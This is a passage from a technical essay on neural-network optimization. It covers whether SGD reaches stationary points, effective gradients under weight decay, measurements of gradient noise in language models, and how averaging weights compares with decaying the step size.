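The cross-entropy loss explains why. If the network gives the correct class probability p, the loss on that example is −ln p, and the gradient with respect to the network's outputs has norm at most √2(1 − p). Since 1 − p is never more than −ln p, a small loss forces a small gradient with respect to the weights, as long as the weights stay bounded and the normalized weights don't shrink towards zero. On ImageNet the constant-step runs ended with a loss of 2 or more, so this bound allows a large gradient.

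They therefore distinguish models that can fit their training data from models that can't. The comparison of narrow and wide convolutional networks described earlier supports this distinction, although the wide network's loss kept falling only at small step sizes.

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measured gradients on four tasks, using all the data for images and samples of 100,000 for text. On CIFAR-10, the gradient norm fell under both SGD with momentum and AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step. It rose on ImageNet and hardly fell for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. For BERT, a text model with 110 million weights, it fell under AdamW.

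BERT doesn't fit the dividing line neatly. It can't have memorized its training text, because a million updates did not get through the text even once, yet its gradient decreased. A decrease is still a weaker result than going to zero. The ImageNet result is more surprising, since under the classical theory the gradient should shrink or level off during training. We have to check whether the gradient norm measures what it seems to before accepting that result.

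### Short weights make steep gradients

Weight decay shrinks normalized weights, and the gradient on them is inversely proportional to their length, so the gradient norm can rise while the network's outputs barely change. *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2022) uses the effective gradient, ‖∇L‖·‖θ‖, which is the gradient norm after rescaling the weights to length 1. The matching effective step size is η/‖θ‖².

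This correction explains much of the odd ImageNet pattern. When gradient steps and weight decay balance, the fourth power of the weight length is proportional to η, as in the ideal-gas calculation. Cutting η tenfold then shortens the weights by a factor of 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.78, which by itself would raise a gradient norm of 0.40–0.50 at η = 0.1 to 0.71–0.89 at η = 0.01. The 300-epoch run gave norms of 0.6–1.0.

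Dividing the gradient by the noise also removes the effect of length, because both scale as 1/‖θ‖. The midpoints of the plotted ranges give a ratio of about 0.12 at η = 0.1 and 0.08 at η = 0.01, so the smaller step gave a smaller gradient relative to the noise, as the classical theory predicts. These are rough figures from plots, and not all of ResNet101's weights are scale-invariant, but the claim that smaller steps take a network farther from stationarity looks doubtful.

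The claim that the gradient doesn't vanish is better supported. The 300-epoch run made about 1.5 million updates. By the earlier estimate, that is several times as many as the length needs to settle at η = 0.01. If the length has settled, a steady gradient norm means a steady effective gradient.

Changes in the length of the weights can also make a vanishing gradient harder to detect. If the effective gradients on the batches shrink by a factor of 100 while the length stays in balance, the weights become 10 times shorter, so the ordinary gradient norm falls by only a factor of 10.

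The gradient doesn't always vanish after it is corrected for length. Kodryan and colleagues give an example with two weights and no noise, the loss x²/(x² + y²), which depends only on the angle φ between the weights and the y-axis. The loss is sin²φ and the effective gradient is |sin 2φ|. With the length held at 1 and a step size of 2, weights at φ = 30° have a gradient of 0.87 and take a step of length 1.73, or tan 60°. This turns them by 60° to −30°, and the next step turns them back, so the loss stays at ¼ forever. Below a step size of 1, the weights converge to the minimum.

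They found the same two kinds of behaviour in networks trained for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the length of the weight vector fixed. The loss converged at small effective step sizes and fluctuated well above the minimum at medium ones, while training diverged at large ones. However, they recorded the average norm of the batch gradients, which includes the noise, so their measurements don't give the size of the full gradient alone.

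A small gradient norm can be just as misleading. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) notes that batch gradients in language-model training are small. But if a gradient had norm 0.1 and the weights had length 1,000, the effective gradient would be 100. The paper also reports training a model with 7 billion weights using SGD at a step size of 300, with clipping to control gradient spikes. Small gradients were enough for training to make progress at this large step size, and the gap in validation loss between SGD and Adam shrank from over 50% to about 2.3%.

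### Why gradients grow at the end of training

In long language-model runs, the gradient norm often rises as the step size approaches zero. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) shows this for a model with 120 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens, whose gradient norm more than doubled. Runs of 10 billion tokens were too short to show the effect.

The explanation is again the balance between gradient steps, which lengthen normalized weights, and weight decay γ, which shortens them. Solved for the ratio of the batch gradient g to the weights, the balance gives

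‖g‖/‖θ‖ = √(2γ/η).

For η = 0.1 and γ = 10⁻⁴ the ratio is 0.045. Defazio trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at these settings without momentum. The network's normalized layers started with different ratios, but all soon reached the predicted value and stayed there.

When a schedule has cut the step size to 1% of its peak, the balanced ratio is ten times as high, so the weights have to shrink and the gradients grow to reach it. Smaller steps also make the weights' length adjust more slowly, so the actual ratio lags behind the balanced one while both climb steeply.

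To correct this, Defazio multiplies the weight decay by the ratio of η to its peak value, which keeps the target ratio constant. In the language model, this largely removed the rise in the gradient norm and lowered the loss. On ImageNet, it removed the sudden rise at the end but left a slow upward trend through the whole run. Defazio doesn't explain this trend, which may reflect a real change in the loss surface.

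These experiments measure the norm of the batch gradient. Defazio remarks that when a model sees its data only once, we shouldn't expect gradients to reach zero even near a minimum, because the labels are inherently noisy. This is true of batch gradients, but the full gradient is still zero at any minimum, so we can't tell from this remark whether training reaches one.

Shrinking weights can also destabilize training. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) point out in *Weight-norm Criticality* that halving the length of normalized weights quadruples the curvature of the loss with respect to them, so strong weight decay can eventually push the curvature past 2/η. In a transformer with 187 million weights, higher weight decay produced more frequent loss spikes. A jump in the gradient norm may therefore reflect a real instability as well as a change of scale.

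### Measurements on language models

Large training runs often split the work across several processors, and their gradients can be used to measure the size of the full gradient. Each processor uses a separate batch, so the noise in their gradients is independent, and the average inner product between gradients from different processors equals ‖∇L‖². *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an equivalent formula in 433 training runs and recorded ‖∇L‖² separately from σ², the noise variance of single examples. The ratio σ²/‖∇L‖², called the gradient noise scale, is the batch size at which the noise and the full gradient contribute equally to the squared norm of the batch gradient. Since σ² and ‖∇L‖² both scale as 1/‖θ‖², the ratio doesn't depend on the weight length ‖θ‖.

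The language models had between 22 million and 1 billion weights and trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. Their noise scale reached about a million tokens, so in a batch of that size the full gradient still made up about half of the batch gradient's squared norm. The noise scale reached tens of thousands of images for image classifiers and was in the hundreds for image generators.

In the two-point example with η = ½, the noise variance is ¼ and the mean squared gradient is 1/12, so their ratio, the noise scale, is 3. At smaller step sizes it grows roughly like 1/η. An invariant measure would thus produce a finite noise scale, whereas if a run approached a stationary point while the noise persisted, the noise scale would grow without limit. Aach and colleagues found that the noise scale increased during training, but the language-model runs also lowered the step size to 10% of its peak,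 which raises the noise scale too. In one comparison, raising the step size up to 16-fold changed the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the noise scale at checkpoints of two language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. It was several orders of magnitude below 4,096 documents, the largest batch size that didn't harm training late in the run. This implies that the noise scale was at most a few dozen documents, so the full gradient was large compared with the noise in a batch of several hundred.

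The loss can also flatten only because the steps have become tiny. *K2-V2* (2025) describes pre-training a model with 70 billion weights, where the loss and the norm of the weights stalled once the step size fell below 1% of its peak. The team then changed the schedule to hold the step size at that level for the rest of pre-training.

A different measurement by Tran and colleagues doesn't depend on the weight length. After each update, they took the inner product of the update with a fresh batch gradient at the new weights. If training moved steadily downhill, the average would be negative. It was positive in almost every deep network they trained, so on average the loss sloped upward in the direction of the update and the step had overshot. The exception was GPT-2 on one text dataset, where the average became positive when they shuffled the data. The average is also positive, at 1/24, under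 the invariant measure in the two-point example at η = ½.

Curvature measurements suggest that language models don't end up at minima either. Cai, Huang and colleagues (*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, 2026) found directions of negative curvature throughout training in models with up to 787 million weights. The negative curvature was usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. Its presence rules out a local minimum at the weights they examined, but not a saddle point, where the gradient is also zero.

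Like networks trained on ImageNet, these models don't fit their training data exactly, and their gradients are clearly nonzero. But training stops for most of them while the loss is still falling, so their nonzero gradients may only mean that training is unfinished and are weak evidence that the weights have reached an invariant measure.

### The measurement that would decide it

To test this, one would train a model too small to fit its data, with constant step size and weight decay, until the average loss and the weight length of each layer stop changing. A schedule would shift the balance that sets the weight lengths, which could itself change the gradient. At regular intervals, one would compute gradients on two large independent batches and take their inner product layer by layer. This estimates the squared length of the full gradient without the upward bias that comes from squaring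 the gradient of a single batch. For each normalized layer, one would multiply the estimate by the squared weight length.

If the result levels off above zero and stays there as the run gets several times longer, the weights aren't converging to a stationary point, but if it keeps falling, they may be. Repeating the run at three or four step sizes would also show whether the squared effective gradient shrinks in proportion to the step size, as it would on a fixed quadratic loss, or more slowly because the curvature is higher at smaller step sizes.

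The closest existing data are the 75 image-generator runs in *OpenGNS*, which used a constant step size and lasted up to about 800,000 updates. Aach and colleagues recorded the squared full gradient with the noise removed, but they used AdamW, and the published files don't include weight lengths. Repeating a few runs with SGD and saving the length of each layer's weights would supply most of the missing data.

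## What is lost when only the last iterate is considered

Training stops when the schedule or the budget runs out, and people usually keep the final weights. This loses almost nothing if the weights have converged to a point, because the late iterates are then nearly identical. But if the weights are still moving under an invariant measure, the last iterate is a single random draw from that measure.

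### The average can have a limit when the weights have none

In the two-point example with η = ½, the weight keeps jumping around the interval [0, 1] while its running average converges to ½. The same can happen without noise. Suppose we run gradient descent with η = 1 on

L(θ) = (4/3)θ³ − (3/2)θ²

from a starting weight between 0 and 1. The update is then θ ← 4θ(1 − θ), the logistic map, a standard example of chaos, and it keeps the weight between 0 and 1. The minimum is at θ = ¾, but the curvature there is 3, above the stability threshold 2/η = 2, so nearby iterates move away from it. If two runs start 10⁻⁷ apart, the distance between them roughly doubles at each update, and after about 25 updates their weights are unrelated. The loss keeps moving between −0.281 and 0.

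The time averages are still predictable. From almost every starting point, the empirical measure converges to the one with density 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))), and the average loss converges to −7/48, about −0.146. Chandramoorthy and colleagues simulated gradient descent on similar one-weight losses. The runs converged to minima at small step sizes, cycled at larger ones, and became chaotic at some even larger ones.

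### A single reading of the loss

Zhang and colleagues computed the ImageNet training loss in two ways. The first is the usual running average, which takes the loss on each mini-batch at the weights SGD had when it reached that batch. For the second, they froze the weights at the end of each epoch and computed the loss on all the batches. Both use every training image, but the running average covers about 5,000 settings of the weights per epoch instead of one, and its curve was much smoother.

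In the two-point example at η = ½, the loss of a single iterate has mean 0.167 and standard deviation 0.037, while the minimum is 0.125. Averaging the loss over 5,000 consecutive iterates reduces the standard deviation to 0.0007. If a second training recipe has the same fluctuations and a mean loss lower by 0.02, its final loss will be lower than the first recipe's only two times in three.

In a network with many weights, independent fluctuations should partly cancel. If 10,000 directions contributed equally and independently to the excess loss, its standard deviation would be only about 1% of its mean. A visibly jagged loss curve for a network with millions of weights therefore suggests that a few directions, or many moving together, cause much of the fluctuation.

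A smooth running-average loss curve is weak evidence that the time average has converged. An average of 5,000 readings looks smooth even if the loss is slowly drifting. While the loss is falling, the running average also lags behind it, because the average includes losses computed with weights from early in the epoch.

### A balance that holds only on average

The loss stays level because, averaged over the invariant measure, updates add as much loss as they remove. At a single setting of the weights, the amounts added and removed generally differ. In the two-point example at η = ½, the expected change in loss over the next update is 1/32 − (3/8)(θ − ½)². This is positive for 58% of the iterates and negative for the rest, so someone who examined only the final weights would expect the loss to rise or fall depending on when training stopped.

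The gradient at a single iterate is just as unreliable. About 2% of the iterates lie within 0.01 of the minimum, where the full gradient is at most 0.01, compared with a typical value of 0.29. If the last iterate were one of these, the run would seem to have reached a stationary point.

The theorem that a smaller step lowers the loss also holds only on average. If we cut the step size from ½ to ¼, the mean loss falls by 1/96 on the next update, but the expected loss rises for 38% of the iterates. These iterates are already so close to the minimum that even the smaller step adds more loss than it removes.

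### Averaging the weights in the two-point example

Averaging the weights along the run gives a much better model than the last iterate. The update is θₖ₊₁ − θₖ = η(xₖ − θₖ), where xₖ is the data point drawn at update k. If we add this up over n updates, the intermediate weights on the left cancel, and dividing by ηn gives

average of θ₀, …, θₙ₋₁ = average of the data drawn + (θ₀ − θₙ)/(ηn).

The last term is at most 1/(ηn) in size, which is 0.02 for η = ½ and n = 100. The average of 100 data points has variance 1/400, so the expected excess loss of the averaged weight is about 0.00125. The expected excess loss of the last iterate is 1/24, or about 0.042, which is about 33 times as much.

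The last iterate does worse because it is an average of the data that favors recent points, with weight ½ on the newest, ¼ on the one before, ⅛ on the one before that, and so on. Its variance equals that of an ordinary average of three points, however long the run.

A small constant step size would also reduce the variance. To match the averaged weight's excess loss, the last iterate needs η ≈ 0.02. But at that step size, a run that starts from θ = 0 still has 13% of its initial error after 100 updates, and its total excess loss is about 0.0035. Averaging lets the run use large steps, which remove the initial error quickly, while reducing the noise they cause.

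If the loss isn't quadratic, averaging doesn't remove the bias described earlier, the gap between the mean of the invariant measure and the minimum. Hu and colleagues prove this for x²/2 + a(sin x − x), with a between 0 and 1 and Gaussian gradient noise. The minimum is at 0, but the stationary mean is always positive. They call this an inherent limitation of averaging at a constant step size, though the bias is small in their example. With a = ½, noise variance 1 and step size 0.1, the mean is about 0.013 and its excess loss is about 0.00009, compared with 0.026 for the last iterate. The excess loss from the bias shrinks like the square of the step size, while the last iterate's is only proportional to the step size.

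### Averaging in networks and its relation to smaller steps

Averaging the iterates of a stochastic algorithm goes back to Ruppert in 1988 and to Polyak and Juditsky in 1992. Deep learning uses two main versions. Stochastic weight averaging takes the plain average of weights saved at regular intervals. An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a second copy of the weights and updates it by θ̄ ← βθ̄ + (1 − β)θ, which gives recent weights more influence. The second copy takes up memory, which *Through the River* (2025) describes as a bottleneck for large language models.

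Hu and colleagues give the fraction of the stationary variance that remains after an EMA, for a quadratic loss with curvature h:

(1 − β)(1 + βb) / [(1 + β)(1 − βb)], with b = 1 − ηh.

With β = 0.9999, the value used in their experiments, the EMA leaves 0.1% of the noise variance where ηh = 0.1, 9% where ηh = 0.001, and half where ηh = 0.0001. It removes nearly all the noise in steep directions and little of it in the flattest ones, where the weights barely move over the roughly 10,000 updates that the average covers.

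Averaging iterates resembles cutting the step size η. Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023), in *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, describe SGD near a minimum as circling on an ellipsoid whose size is proportional to √η. The midpoint of two iterates far apart in a run lies inside the ellipsoid, at about 1/√2 of its size, where a run with half the step size would circle. They predicted that averaging just two such iterates would improve accuracy considerably, and confirmed this for residual networks on ImageNet.

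Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, derive a more general correspondence between averaging checkpoints and lowering the step size. Each checkpoint equals the starting weights plus all the updates since. If we take four consecutive checkpoints, beginning with the starting weights, three contain the first update, two the second and one the third. Their equal-weight average is therefore the starting weights plus ¾ of the first update, ½ of the second and ¼ of the third, as if the step size had fallen linearly. Other averaging weights imitate other schedules, such as a cosine.

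The correspondence isn't exact, because the updates come from the run with a constant step size. If the step size had fallen, the weights would have followed a different path and the later gradients would have been different. The two-point example shows how much this can matter.

| Method over 100 updates, starting from the invariant measure at η = ½ | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|
| Last iterate, constant step | 0.042 |
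| Average of two iterates far apart | 0.021 |
| Last iterate, step falling linearly from ½ to 1/200 | 0.0040 |
| Average of all 100 iterates | 0.0012 |

The linear decay is about three times worse than the average that is supposed to imitate it, but the earlier schedule 1/4, 1/5, …, 1/100 matches the average almost exactly. This is because the iterate at η = ½ is as accurate as an average of three data points, and each later step gives the newest point the same weight as each of the others. The correspondence between decay and averaging is accurate in flat directions, where the gradient hardly changes during the averaging window.

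### Long constant phases in language models

Many language models are now trained with a step size that is held constant after a warmup and lowered only at the end. This warmup-stable-decay schedule lets a team extend the constant phase when more data arrives, whereas with a cosine schedule the team must choose the length of the run in advance. Tian and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5 among the models that use it.

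Theory offers some support for a short decay. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) models mathematically how the loss depends on the schedule. For tasks that are hard to learn, the best schedule of this type in the model uses the largest stable step size, and the share of the run spent on decay shrinks like N^(−κ), where N is the length of the run and κ depends on the task. If κ is 0.2, for example, the share is about 2.5 times smaller for a run 100 times as long.

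Experiments that vary the share of training spent decaying the learning rate can be hard to interpret. *IMU-1* (2026) reports a training loss of 3.188 with no decay, 3.234 with a 10% decay, 3.125 with 20% and 3.172 with 30%, and concludes that 20% exactly matches a cosine schedule. The loss is oddly higher with a 10% decay than with none, which suggests that measurement noise is as large as the differences. All the reported values are multiples of 1/64 rounded to three decimals, so an exact match means agreement only to within about 0.016.

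Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, asked whether averaging can replace the decay. They trained models with 150 million and 300 million weights, using about 20 tokens per weight as the base training length. They tuned a separate cosine run for each multiple of that length, and compared these runs with one long run that used a constant step size and an EMA whose half-life was always 4% of the training so far. They chose the long run's settings at four times the base length. The 150-million model's loss stayed within about 0.005 of the tuned cosine runs at up to 32 times the base length. The 300-million model did better than the cosine runs at every length from 4 to 16 times the base.

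With a batch size of 4,096, which greatly reduces the noise, a constant step size with averaging generally beat cosine decay in all but the shortest runs. The quadratic model predicts this, because decaying the step size mostly slows training when there is little noise to remove. The runs used AdamW without weight decay, so they don't test the case where weight decay and step size together determine the norm of the weights.

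Tian and colleagues tested a larger model, a mixture-of-experts network with 16.3 billion weights, of which 1.4 billion are active for any one token. After 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant step size, they trained two branches on another 400 billion tokens. They lowered the step size in one branch, and in the other they kept it constant and averaged the saved checkpoints. The average benchmark score was 62.7 with decay and 64.0 with averaging. These scores are for the best checkpoint from each branch, chosen using the same benchmarks, so selection may account for part of the difference. The length of the averaging window mattered more than the number of checkpoints in it.

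In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3.7 billion weights, which generates text by removing noise, on 4 trillion tokens with no decay. After training, they reconstructed an EMA from the saved training states. The EMA lowered the held-out loss and raised the mean score on six multiple-choice tests from 41.8% to 43.4%, where guessing gives 37.5%. Most of the gain in the score came from one test, ARC-Easy.

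### Diffusion models

Hu and colleagues compared averaging and decay in an image generator with 675 million weights. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. The results after 400,000 updates were as follows.

| Recipe | FID on 5,000 images |
|---|---|
| Constant step with EMA | 9.21 |
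| Decay over the last 40,000 updates, no EMA | 9.49 |
| Same decay with EMA | 9.12 |
| Schedule-Free | 9.05 |

Schedule-Free is an optimizer that keeps its base step size constant, computes gradients at a mixture of the current weights and their running average, and returns the average. Across the checkpoints tested, the constant-step run was 1.8 to 4.4 points worse without averaging than with it. Reducing the noise therefore mattered far more than the choice among these recipes.

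Combining decay with averaging usually worked better than using either alone. The EMA improved the model at all five decay endpoints, and decay with EMA beat the constant step with EMA at four of the five. This suggests that decay and averaging are not exact substitutes.

Decay with EMA had the lowest variability between checkpoints, but it did not give the best model. Over the next 5,000 updates, its loss rose slightly while the loss of the other two averaged recipes kept falling, because the decay had removed most of the model's ability to learn along with the noise.

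### Generalization without a final set of weights

Theorists often use algorithmic stability to explain why a trained model does well on new data. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the loss of the final model on any example. This definition works poorly when the final model is a random draw.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 points, half of them 0 and half 1, and we fit one weight with η = ½ as before. Two independent runs end at unrelated weights, and their losses on the point 0 differ by 1/6 on average, even if the datasets are identical. But the time-averaged loss on the point 0 changes by only about 0.0005 if we replace one of the zeros with a one. If both runs drew their examples in the same order, their final weights would also stay close here, because the updates contract. In deep networks small differences can grow, which is why bounds that track two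 runs step by step get worse with training time.

Chandramoorthy and colleagues therefore define stability through time averages. Let ⟨ℓ_z⟩_S be the long-run average loss on an example z when the training set is S. The algorithm is statistically stable with coefficient β if, for every z,

|⟨ℓ_z⟩_S − ⟨ℓ_z⟩_S′| ≤ β

whenever S and S′ differ in one example. If training does converge to a point, this is the classical definition.

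Their first theorem bounds the gap between the time-averaged loss on new data and on the n training examples. If no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

β + 2(nβ + M)√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 50,000, M = 10 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.16 if β = 1/n and 0.87 if β = 0.001. It tightens with more data only if β shrinks faster than 1/√n. The bound concerns the average loss over the weights a run visits, so it applies to a model picked at random from late in training. Chandramoorthy and colleagues point out that their definition gives no information about the stability of the averaged weights.

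A second theorem bounds β by a constant times 1/(n(1 − λ)), where the distance between the distribution of the loss and its limit shrinks by a factor of λ at each update. The paper concludes that algorithms that mix faster generalize better. The constant contains a factor of η, though, because replacing one example changes an average update by an amount proportional to η/n. In the two-point example, 1 − λ is also proportional to η, so the two factors cancel, and raising the step size speeds up mixing without improving stability. The proof also assumes that the distribution of the weights mixes exponentially fast from suitable starts, which is hard to establish for a network.

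They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by replacing 0% to 50% of the labels at random. For each noise level they trained 45 pairs of networks on datasets that differed in one example, and averaged the test loss over 1,200 epochs. For both VGG16 and ResNet18, the test error and the difference within pairs, which estimates a lower bound on β, increased with the label noise. This estimate includes any difference that two runs on identical data would show.

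For ResNet18, the gap between training and test error shrank at 50% noise, even though the estimate of β was highest there, because the network could no longer fit the training labels. The size of the correlations between test losses at different times did rank the noise levels in the same order as the gap, but this result comes from five noise levels on one dataset.

All of this assumes that the time-averaged loss on each example doesn't depend on where training starts. This assumption is easy to violate. Recall the loss ½(|θ| − 1)², with basins at 1 and −1 and pushes too weak to move θ between them. Both basins have the same average training loss. But if a test example has loss ½(θ − 1)², its average is 0.135 for runs in the positive basin and 2.135 for runs in the negative one. Since the average depends on the basin, ⟨ℓ_z⟩_S has no single value and the theorem doesn't apply.

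### What the time average leaves out

People deploy one set of weights, and an invariant measure doesn't specify which one to use. The average loss under the measure is the expected loss of a random late iterate. Averaging the outputs of several checkpoints uses the distribution rather than a single point from it, and with cross-entropy loss, the loss of the averaged logits is never higher than the checkpoints' average loss. But this multiplies the computation for every prediction by the number of checkpoints.

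Averaging the weights themselves gives a single model, but that model can be bad if the run visits several basins. In the example with basins at 1 and −1, pushes of strength λ = 1.1 move the weight from one basin to the other about every 20 updates, and the running average of the weights converges to 0. The loss there is ½, while a typical iterate has a loss of about 0.2. Averaging the weights from independent training runs of a network causes a similar problem, because the hidden units are usually in different orders in different runs.

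Averaging also can't reach a basin that the run never visits, so if small steps trap the run in one basin, its average stays there too. The exponential speed-up that Ozgul and colleagues prove for decaying steps comes from the large early steps, which carry the weights over barriers. Averaging a run with large steps may mix several basins, whereas decaying the steps leaves the run in one of them.

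The empirical measure also discards the order of events. Suppose a run spends 900,000 updates at a loss of 3 and then, after a cut in the step size, 100,000 updates at a loss of 2. The time-averaged loss is 2.9, but the final model has a loss of 2. A run that visited the same weights in reverse order would have the same empirical measure but end at a loss of 3. Averages used in practice avoid this problem by covering only recent updates, but they still lag while the model is learning. An EMA with β = 0.9999 trails a steadily moving weight by about 10,000 updates.

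The theorems of Zhang and colleagues don't cover the last iterate. For strongly convex losses, Lee and colleagues analyze both the last iterate and the average. At a fixed step size, the average converges to the stationary mean while the individual iterates keep fluctuating. As the step size shrinks and the runs get longer, the last iterate's distribution approaches a Gaussian around the minimum, with a variance proportional to the step size. A single draw from that Gaussian gives a good model when the step size is small, which helps explain why keeping the last iterate works well after the step size is decayed.
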